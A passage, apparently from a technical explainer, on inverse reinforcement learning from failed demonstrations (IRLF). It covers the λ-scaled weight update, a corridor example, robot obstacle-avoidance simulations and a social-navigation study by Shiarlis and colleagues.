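(learner's total − total in the failures) / λ,

with both totals measured from the starting states of the failed runs. A feature that the failures contain more of than the learner does gets a negative weight, which pushes the learner further away from it. The constant λ starts large, so that the failures count for little at first, and shrinks as training proceeds. Without this gradual change, the learned policy tended to oscillate.

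Failed demonstrations can provide information about states that successful ones never visit. If all the successful runs in the corridor start in state 2, they never visit state 1. A failed run that starts in state 1 and stays there has a discounted total of 10 for that state, while a learner that leaves at once has a total of 1. With λ = 10, the failure lowers the weight of state 1 by 0.9. In a simulation where a robot had to reach a target without hitting a moving obstacle, ordinary IRL learned a reward that was flat around the obstacle because the successful runs kept away from it, while IRLF learned that the obstacle was bad.

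A failed attempt is rarely wrong in every respect. A robot may hit someone but still reach the right place. Shiarlis and colleagues tested this with failures that reached the target but collided with the obstacle. IRLF still did better than ordinary IRL, because the requirement to match the successes takes priority where successful and failed runs agree. In another test, IRLF kept its advantage when the successful demonstrations covered 2,000 starting states and the failures only five.

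Shiarlis and colleagues also collected 47 runs of a person steering a real robot politely around people. For safety, they used a simulator to record 59 failures, in which the robot ran into people, followed them or stood too close. Since nobody knew the true reward, they fitted one reward to each set of runs, treated both as the truth and generated new demonstrations from them. IRLF again did better, but the demonstrators in this test fit the maximum entropy model by construction.

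IRLF needs correct labels. It has no way to detect errors in them, so a good run mislabeled as a failure will push the learner away from what the demonstrator wanted.
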